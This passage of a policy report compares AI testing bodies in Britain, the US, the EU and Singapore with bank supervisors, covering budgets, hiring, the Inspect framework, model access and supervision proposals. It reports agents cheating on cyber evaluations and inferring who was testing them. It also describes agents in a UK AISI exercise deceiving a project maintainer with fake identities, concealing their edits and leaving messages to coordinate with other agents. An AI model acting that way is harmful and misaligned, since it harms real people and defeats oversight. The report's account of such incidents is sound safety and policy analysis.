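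The law lets the Commission exempt an appointment from open competition when the needs of the civil service justify it. The Commission piloted "Class Approvals", which covered a small number of appointments at once. UK AISI could hire for specified types of role if it followed a set process, including technical and behavioural interviews, and reported regularly on how it used the exemption. The Commission raised the limit on appointments as its confidence grew, and has since offered the same arrangement to other organisations.

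A government can also use exemptions like these to give jobs to its friends, so publicity is an important safeguard. The Commission publishes the most senior exceptions, and every six months it lists people hired under bulk approvals. Asked about its exceptions since the July 2024 election, DSIT said in its *Response* that many of the recent ones were for technical staff at the institute, with skills the civil service lacked.

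The Commission calls its own pilot a success but doesn't report how long hiring took or how many recruits stayed. Still, the institute more than tripled its technical staff in about two years, which would have been difficult if it had lost most of its candidates to slow paperwork.

However, many of these jobs are temporary. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists a head of testing with a 24-month appointment. Two years is enough to design a good test, but a tester whose contract is about to end will be looking for another job, quite possibly at a developer whose models the institute tests. Two years is also a short time to get other people using a new tool, as the ECB found with Heimdall.

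The institute's leadership has also changed quickly. Beaumont was in charge in December 2025, but by November 2026 it had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Jade Leung stepped down as chief technology officer at the end of September for personal reasons and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). These changes look orderly, but a body that relies on personal relationships with a few developers loses some of those ties each time a leader leaves.

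### CAISSI's missing directors and unpublished reports

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a November Associated Press report carried by ABC News, puts CAISSI's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. This is consistent with the British figure of £60 million, or about $80 million.

The American centre has had much more trouble with its leadership. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of its parent institute, NIST, is now also the centre's acting director.

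CAISI has also stopped publishing its research. In July 2026 it was still releasing joint work with UK AISI, including an assessment of Kimi K3, which they found worse at hacking than the leading closed American models. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped releasing reports.

Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's officials to report informally to one of its offices. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre and instead pointed to President Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, a group led by four officials that has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

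Critics of the new arrangement worry that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. The British case supports them to some extent, since Leung advised the prime minister while serving as UK AISI's chief technology officer, and the institute kept publishing.

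Political closeness is more worrying when a testing body also keeps its results private, and the two together are worse than either alone. Outsiders may notice if a published report is late or oddly mild, but they have almost no chance of detecting interference in a body that publishes nothing and takes informal instructions. As with BaFin and the German finance ministry, nobody has produced concrete evidence of interference at CAISSI, but a government can't expect people to trust a tester just because no such evidence has emerged.

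### Bills to put the centre into law

CAISI exists at the discretion of the executive branch. In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would give it a basis in law, Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. The bill, by the Republican Jay Obernolte, would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

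Obernolte himself called $20 million insufficient. He proposed an amendment to provide $100 million a year, more than UK AISI's current budget, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also proposed removing the bill's cap on the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire, and withdrew that amendment too. The committee's chairman supports a higher budget but didn't want the figure to endanger the bill.

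Even if the bill passes, Congress would have to appropriate the money separately. In November, the Associated Press still gave the centre's allocation as $10 million. Obernolte has also worked with the Democrat Lori Trahan on a much broader draft that would give the centre a legal basis, set rules for frontier models and override many state AI laws. Its breadth gives opponents more to object to. In August, another Democrat, Suhas Subramanyam, was pushing for a September committee session on the FRONTIER Act, with new language on containing AI models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

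A law would make the centre harder for a president to close and might help it recruit, since specialists are unlikely to leave a good job for an office that may soon close. It would do less to protect the centre's findings from its own leaders. A duty to publish results within a fixed time would address the problem at CAISSI more directly.

### Brussels and Singapore

The EU AI Office is hard to compare with the other two because it also writes guidance and enforces a law. In 2025 it had more than 125 staff, but they included lawyers, economists and policy officials as well as technical specialists. It hires under the Commission's ordinary staff rules, which set pay by grade and generally require EU citizenship. The citizenship requirement excludes many of the people who know most about frontier models, since a large share of them are American, British or Chinese.

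The AI Office has therefore looked for outside help. In July 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical work in six parts. Five covered particular dangers, such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control, and the sixth covered software for testing AI agents. The ECB can spend up to about 25 times as much on its supervisory technology contracts. With so little money for outside work, the office needs enough expertise of its own to choose good contractors and notice when their tests are poor.

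Singapore put its AI safety institute in a university. The government set up the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University in 2022 with S$50 million, and gave it the role of AI safety institute in 2024. A university can hire researchers more easily than a ministry, but it has no authority over developers. Small institutes can also share work. In a joint exercise on testing AI agents in 2025, Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, while UK AISI led those on hacking.

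### One developer and one large bank

A rough comparison of these budgets with financial supervisors' spending assumes that six AI companies are close enough to the frontier to need regular testing, and that employing an American bank supervisor costs $300,000 a year, including benefits and overheads. The ECB directly supervises about 110 large banks and collects at least €600 million a year in fees.

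| Authority | Calculation | Spending per firm each year |
|---|---|---|
| ECB, average large bank | €600 million ÷ 110 banks | About €5.5 million |
| Federal Reserve, team for one of the largest banks | 15 to 20 people × $300,000 | $4.5 million to $6 million |
| UK AISI | £60 million ÷ 6 developers | £10 million |
| CAISSI | $10 million ÷ 6 developers | About $1.7 million |

By this measure UK AISI is better funded than a bank supervisor, and CAISI's whole budget would pay for about two of the Fed's teams. But the comparison overstates how well funded both AI bodies are relative to bank supervisors. The ECB's figure of €5.5 million is an average, and its largest banks take up far more of its resources. The Fed's teams can call on specialists elsewhere in the Federal Reserve System, and other agencies examine the same companies.

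UK AISI also spends money on things other than testing. It says it has given more than £15 million in grants, and the Alignment Project, which it runs with partners, has raised £27 million for research on making AI systems do what people intend. If its 100 or so technical staff were divided evenly among developers, each developer would have about 17, which is similar to a Fed team. But the Fed's staff spend their time getting to know one bank, while many of the institute's are inventing tests because the field has few established ones, so probably only a handful know any one developer well.

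### How Inspect runs a test

UK AISI's most widely used product is Inspect, an open-source framework for running evaluations, which it released in 2024. Before that, groups testing a model tended to write their own code to send it questions and record the answers, so their results were hard to compare.

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can break into a computer and find a hidden flag. The tester writes a dataset containing the instructions for each task and the correct flag. Inspect starts a sandbox, an isolated computer environment containing the target, and passes the instructions to the model. A part of the program called the solver controls the attempt. When the model issues a command, Inspect runs it in the sandbox and sends back the output. This continues until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit on time, messages or computing.

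A scorer then checks the answer. For a hidden flag, it only has to compare the answer with the flag. For an essay on chemistry, it can use another AI model to grade it. Inspect records every message, command and score, so a colleague can later see how the model succeeded or failed. The tester can also run the same tasks under the same limits on another developer's model by changing a single setting.

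One attempt isn't enough, because a model may solve a task on one try and fail on the next. If its real success rate is 50%, a rate measured over ten attempts will typically be off by about 16 percentage points. A hundred attempts reduce that to 5 points but cost ten times as much. For a task that the model almost never solves, ten attempts give a fairly precise answer. In September 2026 the institute released another tool, optstop, which saves money by stopping tasks once their results are precise or stable enough and continuing to run the rest.

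Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, now use Inspect. They hope it will become the industry standard, which would lower costs for new testing firms. One flaw in Inspect could then affect many bodies' results, but anyone can read the code, and users don't depend on a vendor to keep prices down or stay in business.

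The institute has added a collection of ready-made tests, software for building sandboxes and tools for analysing transcripts. In June 2026 it published its Engineering Playbook and made public parts of the wider system on which its researchers run evaluations. A government that starts a testing body today can therefore copy much of the software it needs and spend its money on people. The institute can publish the framework without publishing its most sensitive questions, which avoids the main danger that Barr sees in publishing the Fed's models. But developers can train on the ready-made tests, so good scores on those deserve less trust.

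Testers still have to use the tools carefully. In July 2026 the institute reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so scores alone can badly mislead a tester. That may be why the institute has put so much work into reading transcripts. Its Transect tool helps evaluators follow what an agent did and check their interpretation against the record.

Sandboxes can also leak. In April the institute put an agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and worked out a timeline of some of the institute's research. A model that can find out this much may also realise that someone is testing it. The institute has tightened its security since a more serious incident in August, when agents under test acted against real people and organisations.

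### What UK AISI has found

By July 2026 the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. Its first public overview, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, drew on two years of tests, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute* (2025). DIGIT gives the main figures. Models completed under 9% of apprentice-level hacking tasks in 2023 and around 50% in 2025, when one first completed an expert-level task. They could finish hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from less than 5% two years earlier. The length of hacking tasks that models could complete alone was doubling roughly every eight months.

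That last trend was out of date within half a year. In May 2026 the institute said that the length was doubling every few months, that the doubling had sped up, and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. Doubling every eight months nearly triples the length in a year, while doubling every four months would multiply it by eight. An AI testing body that published only once a year could fall behind almost as badly as OFHEO did with its stress test. UK AISI avoids this by publishing short updates between its longer reports.

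Its later work has also paid more attention to what models do without being asked. In September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A high score on a hacking test can matter little if the developer limits who uses the model, but a tendency to attack without instructions could harm even a well-meaning customer.

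### Whether a finding has changed a release

The British government says the institute's findings strengthen developers' safeguards and help companies decide how to deploy their models. For example, in September 2025 OpenAI said the American centre had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day. It also said UK AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse.

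These fixes made the product safer, but they don't show that a government test has delayed or stopped a release. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI had used early access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, to identify risks before their release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). That claim is about finding risks, not about delaying or stopping a release. If a private warning led a developer to postpone a model, neither side would have much reason to announce it, so the public record may well understate the institute's influence.

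Critics can point to failures more easily. The Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told Parliament that the institute's analysis of models before release had not prevented Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing over 3 million sexualised images, according to Westminster Brief. She asked whether it was time to review Britain's voluntary approach. The example is weak evidence about the quality of the tests, because the institute concentrates on security risks such as weapons, hacking, fraud and loss of control. It illustrates more clearly that the institute has no power to block a release.

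The institute can at least get the government's attention. On November 29, 2026, its directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI companies were using AI to build their next models. They believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The next day Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee and called for independent checks on developers (transcribed in Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The Fed's surveillance team got nothing like that response to its warning about Silicon Valley Bank. But the letter was about the whole industry, and a prime minister can endorse a general warning much more easily than he can ask one company to hold back a model it is ready to sell.

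## Access to frontier models: agreements, refusals and accidents in testing

Bank supervisors can demand a bank's records, but UK AISI and its American counterpart see unreleased models only because developers agree to show them. In September 2026, Britain's early access broke down twice, once by a developer's choice and once at the American government's request. Access also carries dangers, as UK AISI had found weeks earlier when AI agents it was testing acted against real people.

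### What each kind of access can show

How much a test can show depends on what the developer provides. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides this into how deeply testers can access the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have to test it.

With black-box access, testers can only send the model questions or tasks and read its replies. That is enough to find obvious dangers, but nobody can try every possible prompt.

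Black-box tests are much more informative if the developer also supplies a version with fewer safeguards. The public version of a model may refuse to break into a computer network, which leaves testers unsure whether it could. They can check with a "helpful-only" version, which the developer hasn't trained to refuse. Developers can also switch off their classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests and answers. And they can share the model's reasoning traces, the working it writes out before it answers, which may reveal that it held back on a task it could have done.

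Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings. For example, language models write in short pieces of text called tokens, and they calculate a probability for each possible next token. Suppose a model would give a particular dangerous answer once in every 1,000 attempts. Testers who ask the question 1,000 times still have a 37% chance of never seeing that answer. But if the answer is three tokens long, and the developer shows them that the model gives those tokens probabilities of 10%, 20% and 5%, they can multiply the three numbers and get 0.1% almost at once. This works best for short answers, because a long one can be worded in too many ways. Grey-box testers can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples. If a little extra training brings out a dangerous ability, someone who stole the model could probably do the same.

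White-box access lets testers see and change what happens inside a model as it runs. They can look for abilities that haven't shown up in its answers, or for a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when its input contains a secret trigger. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators had not yet tried this on a closed model. A developer could allow it without handing over the weights, the numbers that make up the model, if testers worked at its offices or through a controlled connection to its servers. Anybody can have white-box access to an open-weight model, so UK AISI can probably study the inner workings of a Chinese model such as DeepSeek V4-Pro more closely than those of a leading American one.

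Testers also need documents from the developer. If they know which dangerous subjects it removed from the training data, they can check whether the removal worked. With the developer's own test results, they can see whether a reassuring score came from a version with all its safeguards on. Some developers offer only a yes or no instead. OpenAI, for instance, assured the evaluation group METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own, which an outsider can hardly check.

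Charnock and colleagues combine all this into three access levels, each of which includes everything in the level before.

| Level | What testers get | What they can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Queries, versions with fewer safeguards, reasoning traces, basic documents | Whether the model has obvious dangers or weaknesses |
| 2 | Fine-tuning, token probabilities, the methods behind the developer's own tests | A more reliable estimate of the most the model can do, and of how well its safeguards hold |
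| 3 | The model's internals, details of its training data, full internal test reports | The most accurate estimate, including some hidden abilities |

Charnock and colleagues suggest Level 1 for minor updates and Level 3 for cases where the decision to release a model depends on the result. The levels are meant to clarify the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories promise outside evaluators "appropriate" access, a term the code doesn't define. The researchers think Level 1 is the least a signatory can offer, though they accept that others may read the code differently.

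Even Level 1 includes at least 20 business days, which is appropriate for most evaluations according to the code. Developers have often given much less. UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had under a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In a week, testers can run existing tests, but they have little time to design new ones for an unfamiliar model or find out why a test went wrong. The average Italian bank inspection takes about ten times as long.

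Testers can therefore have deep access but too little time to make much use of it. As an example of deep access, OpenAI and Anthropic have let UK AISI and CAISI examine several versions of their safeguards, along with details of how these work and where they are weak, which Charnock and colleagues count as Level 2. Starting earlier gives testers more time, but developers may keep changing a model until shortly before its release, so testers who start a month early may test a version that the public never gets.

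### American agreements and Executive Order 14409

The American government has gradually secured early access to models from more developers. Its testing centre, then called CAISI, already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI when it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Developers also supply versions with reduced safeguards. The new agreements let officials test in classified settings, which presumably helps with subjects where the test questions are secret.

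The new tests were a big change for the Trump administration, which had earlier scrapped security reviews of AI as too burdensome. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the White House began to reconsider after Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos was too dangerous to release publicly because it was so good at finding serious flaws in software. The tests were voluntary, although the administration was also considering compulsory ones. It was unclear what standards CAISI would apply.

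In June the president signed Executive Order 14409, which kept the system voluntary but gave national security agencies a larger role. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains the procedure. A small group of agencies develops classified tests of how well models can hack. If a model crosses a classified threshold, it becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks participating developers to hand it over for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

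Thirty days is about as long as the 20 business days in the EU code, so officials could do thorough work if they got the whole period. But the order covers only hacking, and the threshold isn't public. The director of the National Security Agency helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that no outside expert could catch a mistake. It wants government-funded research centres, which don't depend on AI developers for money, to check the assessments. It also wants the government to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

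Keeping the threshold secret has advantages, though. Unlike OFHEO, which published its stress test, officials can update the threshold without inviting public comment, and developers can't easily train a model to stay below it.

A voluntary system can also involve a good deal of pressure. In June the US government restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect barred foreigners from using them. It lifted the restrictions after Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered officials more early access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* and its related coverage. In July, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that officials had started to decide which companies could use the newest models, a choice developers used to make themselves. A White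 House official told CNBC that the White House doesn't approve companies' releases.

Both accounts may be accurate, since choosing a model's early users is different from approving its release. But a developer that has just temporarily lost its foreign customers has a strong reason to agree to a voluntary test. American bank supervisors have similar leverage over a bank that needs their approval for a merger.

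### Goodwill in Britain, legal powers in the EU

UK AISI has tested models before their release since the winter of 2023-24. Its access sometimes extends beyond the models. In July 2026, for example, it described how its staff had tried to defeat the systems that AI companies use internally to monitor agents. Developers have reasons to cooperate, including free work by very good testers, but they can stop at any time.

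In April 2024 the British and American institutes also agreed to test models together and share access to them. That year they jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Such an agreement lasts only while both governments want it, and it doesn't oblige developers to do anything.

In the EU, by contrast, Article 92 of the AI Act gives the Commission the legal power to evaluate a general-purpose model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can use this power if a company's documents don't settle whether the company is complying with the Act, or if the model may pose risks across the EU. The Commission can request access to the model through the company's software interface or other technical means, including source code. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

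The Act allowed the Commission to begin enforcing these rules on August 2, 2026, so by December it had held this power for four months at most. It has far less practice at examining AI companies than the ECB has at inspecting banks. The power is also better suited to checking a model already on the European market than to getting early access to one. A developer that dislikes the Commission's questions can postpone its European release and sell the model elsewhere in the meantime.

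### How Britain lost early access and regained it

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, for approved partners only. The Financial Times reported that the company had declined to give the model to UK AISI for testing, although it had given access to similar American organisations. According to ITPro, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. British officials were worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. The Cabinet Office said publicly that the institute was still working with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release only the previous week.

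ITPro could not confirm why Anthropic had held the model back, and Anthropic didn't reply to its questions. The American government may have asked Anthropic to do so, as it did with other models later that month. UK AISI might also have been unable to test the new model fully, because it had paused its riskiest hacking tests in August after an accident involving an earlier Mythos model. But OpenAI had shared GPT-6 Astra despite the pause.

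On September 22, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share their new models with UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. Kelly (2026) adds in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Neither company answered Kelly's request for confirmation.

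American officials gave more than one reason. One official told Politico that the developers are American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". The White House also wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received the models, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Reuters, in Deccan Chronicle, 2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) also describes a demand to go first, not a permanent ban. If the policy covered every new model, American agencies must have finished reviewing GPT-6 Astra before Britain tested it in early September.

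The security argument makes sense for an unreleased model that is good at hacking, because the government may need time to fix the flaws the model finds. It is weaker for models that the companies have already launched. If ordinary customers could use those models, keeping them from a friendly government's testers would do little to stop an attacker. UK AISI would mainly have lost the chance to test them earlier and with fewer safeguards.

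On October 11, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), American developers could again share models with UK AISI before release without getting into trouble at home. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that Britain regained access after 17 days, but that is the time between the two newspaper reports, so the actual interruption may have been longer or shorter. The reversal permits developers to share their models but doesn't require them to, so a developer could still decline, as Anthropic reportedly did with Mythos 5.1.

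A legal right to test would have helped Britain with only one of these problems. If Parliament passes the inspection power that the government proposed in October, a developer will find it much harder to refuse on its own initiative. The power will be less useful if the American government tells an American developer not to comply. Britain could respond by keeping the model off its market, but this would hurt British customers as well as the developer.

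Testing second is a problem even when everyone is friendly. If American agencies took their full 30 days and UK AISI then took 20 business days, the two tests would last almost two months. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 only three weeks apart. At that pace, the second tester will probably get a few days with a model, or see it only after release. Joint tests like those of 2024 would avoid the queue. Cavanaugh and Camilleri instead think UK AISI can no longer take early access for granted and should do more work that doesn't depend on it.

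### The security risks of outside testing

Developers often limit access to their models because they fear leaks and theft. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes these risks. The study was written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, and Google supported the project. It draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some from AI companies. The researchers didn't inspect any evaluator's security, so the study can't show how often outside access is unsafe. It doesn't cover testing by government regulators, though public bodies face many of the same risks.

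A spy or a competitor could use a tester's access to copy a model, learn how to build a similar one or tamper with its safeguards. Ordinary security failures are also a danger. Someone may steal a tester's login, or an account may stay open after the test has ended. The intruder at the Comptroller's office also got in through an account that had more access than it should have had. In February 2023, Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on a public file-sharing network.

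Black-box access can be risky too. Anyone who can send a model enough queries can use its replies to train an imitation, and OpenAI has said that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this with OpenAI's models. Hurel and colleagues would therefore match the protections to each test, instead of imposing a blanket restriction or treating shallow access as harmless. They would give testers only the access they need, for only as long as they need it.

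Charnock and colleagues are fairly relaxed about these risks. They think developers could offer Level 2 today, with confidentiality agreements and controlled connections like those that outside inspectors use in other industries. Their view seems reasonable for theft and leaks, but it doesn't address the danger that the model itself might misbehave during a test, which Hurel and colleagues mention but mostly set aside. This happened at UK AISI two months after Hurel and colleagues published their study.

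### The agents that acted against real people

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published on August 4, covers events between July 25 and July 28. The institute was running a hacking exercise in which AI agents had to solve a challenge on a simulated network, and it did 122 runs with seven models. The agents worked on isolated machines, but the institute had deliberately given them the internet access they needed to download tools. It had also switched off the developers' classifiers. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations.

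In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It looked up the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also left messages offering to cooperate with other agents and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents followed them. The reviewer refused to approve the code. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases the only safeguard was a watchful human.

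Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in the same run. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none of 44. The runs weren't independent, because some agents used what an earlier one had left behind. Most of the actions were also part of a single long effort by one agent. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would behave like this elsewhere.

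The institute had left the internet connection open on purpose, and no agent broke out of its isolated machine. Mistakes in the set-up explain part of the behaviour, because in a number of runs faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the exercise. But agents also went beyond it in some runs where they had everything they needed. Staff hadn't thought that models with modern safety training needed to be told not to deceive people, so they gave no such instruction. The institute couldn't establish how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. In October it published a further study of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did.

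The conditions that made the test informative also made the accident possible. Without safeguards, the system a testing body runs may be more dangerous than any that customers can buy. UK AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and admits that it didn't reassess the risk quickly enough as models improved.

The institute responded to the incident better than it had prepared for it. It had no system for watching the agents as they worked, so the behaviour went unnoticed until general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on July 28, up to three days after it began. Staff then stopped every run within about an hour. They contacted the people and organisations affected, published an account a week later and planned an outside review by METR. Country News took the incident as evidence that safeguards around agent testing are lax. That criticism is fair as it applies to the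 monitoring, but the quick disclosure gave other testers a chance to check their own arrangements.

### The pause and the restart

After the incident, UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), dated October 1, describes the changes it made before resuming most of its evaluations that week. Staff must now justify internet access instead of granting it by default. AISI also introduced monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions during a test, and redesigned its tests on the assumption that a capable model may try to go beyond its task. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped with the work.

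The pause lasted up to two months, while developers were releasing several important models. A bank supervisor that suspended inspections for two months could usually catch up later, but an AI tester that misses the weeks before a release can no longer test the model before it comes out.

Tighter controls may also make the tests less realistic. An agent that can reach only a few approved websites isn't in the same position as a real attacker, and it may be more likely to realise it is being tested. UK AISI has partly got round this with simulations like its test of GPT-6 Astra, in which no real person can receive an agent's messages. It is harder to know whether a model would behave the same way with real targets, since testers can't safely try that.

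Other organisations had similar accidents in 2026. ITPro traced incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to "misconfigurations" by one private testing company, Irregular. When several developers rely on the same tester, one wrong setting can affect them all. Financial supervisors may face a similar risk when several of them depend on one software vendor.

In November the Australian government published *Securing AI testing environments*, a guide for organisations that test what AI agents can do in cyber security. It recommends limiting agents' permissions, giving them login details that expire quickly, and rehearsing an emergency shutdown. It also warns testers not to rely only on prompts or built-in safeguards to control a model.

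## Proposals to oversee AI as finance is overseen, and the objections

As of late 2026, American and British AI testing bodies still depend on developers' cooperation and usually can't stop a release when they find a danger. Several proposals would fix this with methods borrowed from finance. They differ on who should examine the developers and who should make the final decision on a release.

### Civil servants with broad powers

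Wills's proposal starts by legally barring developers from training a model with more than a set amount of computing power unless they submit to supervision, much as a company can't take deposits without agreeing to be supervised as a bank. Supervisors would first get regular reports on a developer's activities, safety measures and test results. They could then ask for more information about anything that worried them, and sit in on internal meetings.

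Wills expects supervisors to start with fairly gentle measures, such as passing on one developer's good safety practices to the others. If they later found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke the developer's licence. A government would have informed people in place in case dangers that are still partly speculative became real, and would not have to write detailed rules for them now. Supervisors could also find out about models that a developer uses internally but has never released, which a body that tests only what developers send it cannot do.

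Wills doesn't think every industry needs supervision. A longer paper by Wills, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, sets three conditions for using it: no other kind of regulation can do the job, the goal is important enough to justify the risks of giving officials so much discretion, and supervision could achieve that goal.

Frontier AI probably meets the first two conditions, because fixed rules would quickly go out of date and the possible harm is very large. The third is harder to meet, since powers to gather information are useful only to people who understand the information. Wills suggests that governments can make up for lower pay by offering public service and real authority over decisions. UK AISI's rapid hiring supports this. But American bank regulators found it increasingly hard to keep staff even after Congress let them set their own pay, so a sense of mission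 may help more with recruiting staff than with keeping them.

Discretion also worries developers, since an official could delay a product worth billions without pointing to a broken rule. However, American developers already face similar discretion without a supervisor. In June 2026, the government restricted exports of two Anthropic models and got OpenAI to make major changes to a model of its own. A supervisor with a legal mandate, written reasons and a route of appeal would probably be more predictable than the current arrangement.

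### A permanent team for each developer

Supervision can be occasional or continuous. It is most intensive in banking and nuclear power, where officials monitor particular firms or plants all the time. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives its inspectors offices at the power plants. For AI, continuous attention matters more than an on-site office, because supervisors can do much of the work remotely.

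The case for permanent inspection teams at AI companies rests partly on timing. Tests of AI models cluster around releases, but some of the most serious risks could arise between them, while a developer is using an unreleased model to build the next one. Someone could steal that model, or it could sabotage the research it is helping with. An inspector who visits once a year would probably miss either event. A permanent team would also get to know the company, as the Fed's teams do with the largest banks.

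Such teams are expensive, but there are few companies to cover. Suppose six developers each had a team of 20, as the largest American banks do. If each team member cost $300,000 a year, as a bank supervisor might, the total would be $36 million a year. At $1 million each, closer to what a good AI engineer can earn, it would be $120 million. That is 12 times CAISI's current budget but a tiny fraction of what the developers spend.

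The main danger is that a permanent team starts to think like the company. To guard against this, financial supervisors move staff to another firm every few years, make them wait before joining a company they supervised, and ask colleagues to review their judgements. They also run horizontal examinations, which look at one subject across many firms. An AI supervisor could, for example, compare how all six developers watch their internal agents, which would show the team at each developer whether its own standards had slipped.

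Some of these defences would have greater drawbacks in AI than in banking. A long ban on leaving to work for developers could put off recruits, and rotating staff loses knowledge that a testing body with two-year contracts already struggles to keep. Horizontal examinations seem to offer the best trade-off, since they need no extra staff and make the remaining staff better informed.

### A FINRA for AI

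The proposal with the most political support in 2026 would give oversight of AI to a self-regulatory organisation outside government, like FINRA. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) sets out the most detailed version and describes three essential features: companies have to join, the industry pays, and a government agency can direct or veto what the organisation does. Congress has used this model for futures trading, the reliability of the electricity grid and horse racing.

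In an earlier Lawfare article, Thomas pointed out that part of the structure already exists. Every major American developer except xAI belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that coordinates work on managing risks. But membership is voluntary, no law gives the forum any powers, and no agency oversees it.

| | FINRA | Thomas's AI body |
|---|---|---|
| Who must join | Securities brokers | Companies with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ calculations |
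| Board | 12 public governors, 10 from industry | Two or three more independent governors than industry ones |
| Government supervisor | SEC | A new agency built around CAISSI's testers |
| Who pays | Mostly the member firms | Companies that supply computing power, through a levy |

Pay is the strongest argument for this design. Thomas puts the cost of a good AI engineer at about $1 million a year and thinks Congress will never let a civil servant earn that. CAISI's whole budget would cover ten such people. In principle, Congress could give a public agency industry funding, freedom to set salaries and faster procedures, but Thomas says it has never given a direct regulator all of these and has repeatedly given them to self-regulatory organisations.

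The levy on computing power is clever because, if developers paid directly, the largest one could threaten to withhold money or lobby for a smaller budget. Suppliers of computing power would pay the levy and pass the cost on to all their customers, including users of foreign and open-weight models. For example, a levy of 0.1% on $200 billion of computing would raise $200 million a year. The law would set upper and lower limits on the rate, so that nobody could underfund the organisation or let it grow without restraint.

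The organisation's staff would audit how a developer chooses data, trains its models and monitors them after release. Even models for a developer's own use would have to pass safety tests. A developer could contest a finding. Most disputes would end in an agreed fix, but the developer could appeal to the board, then the government supervisor, then a federal court. The supervisor could also ask the organisation to write a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and write the rule itself if the response was inadequate.

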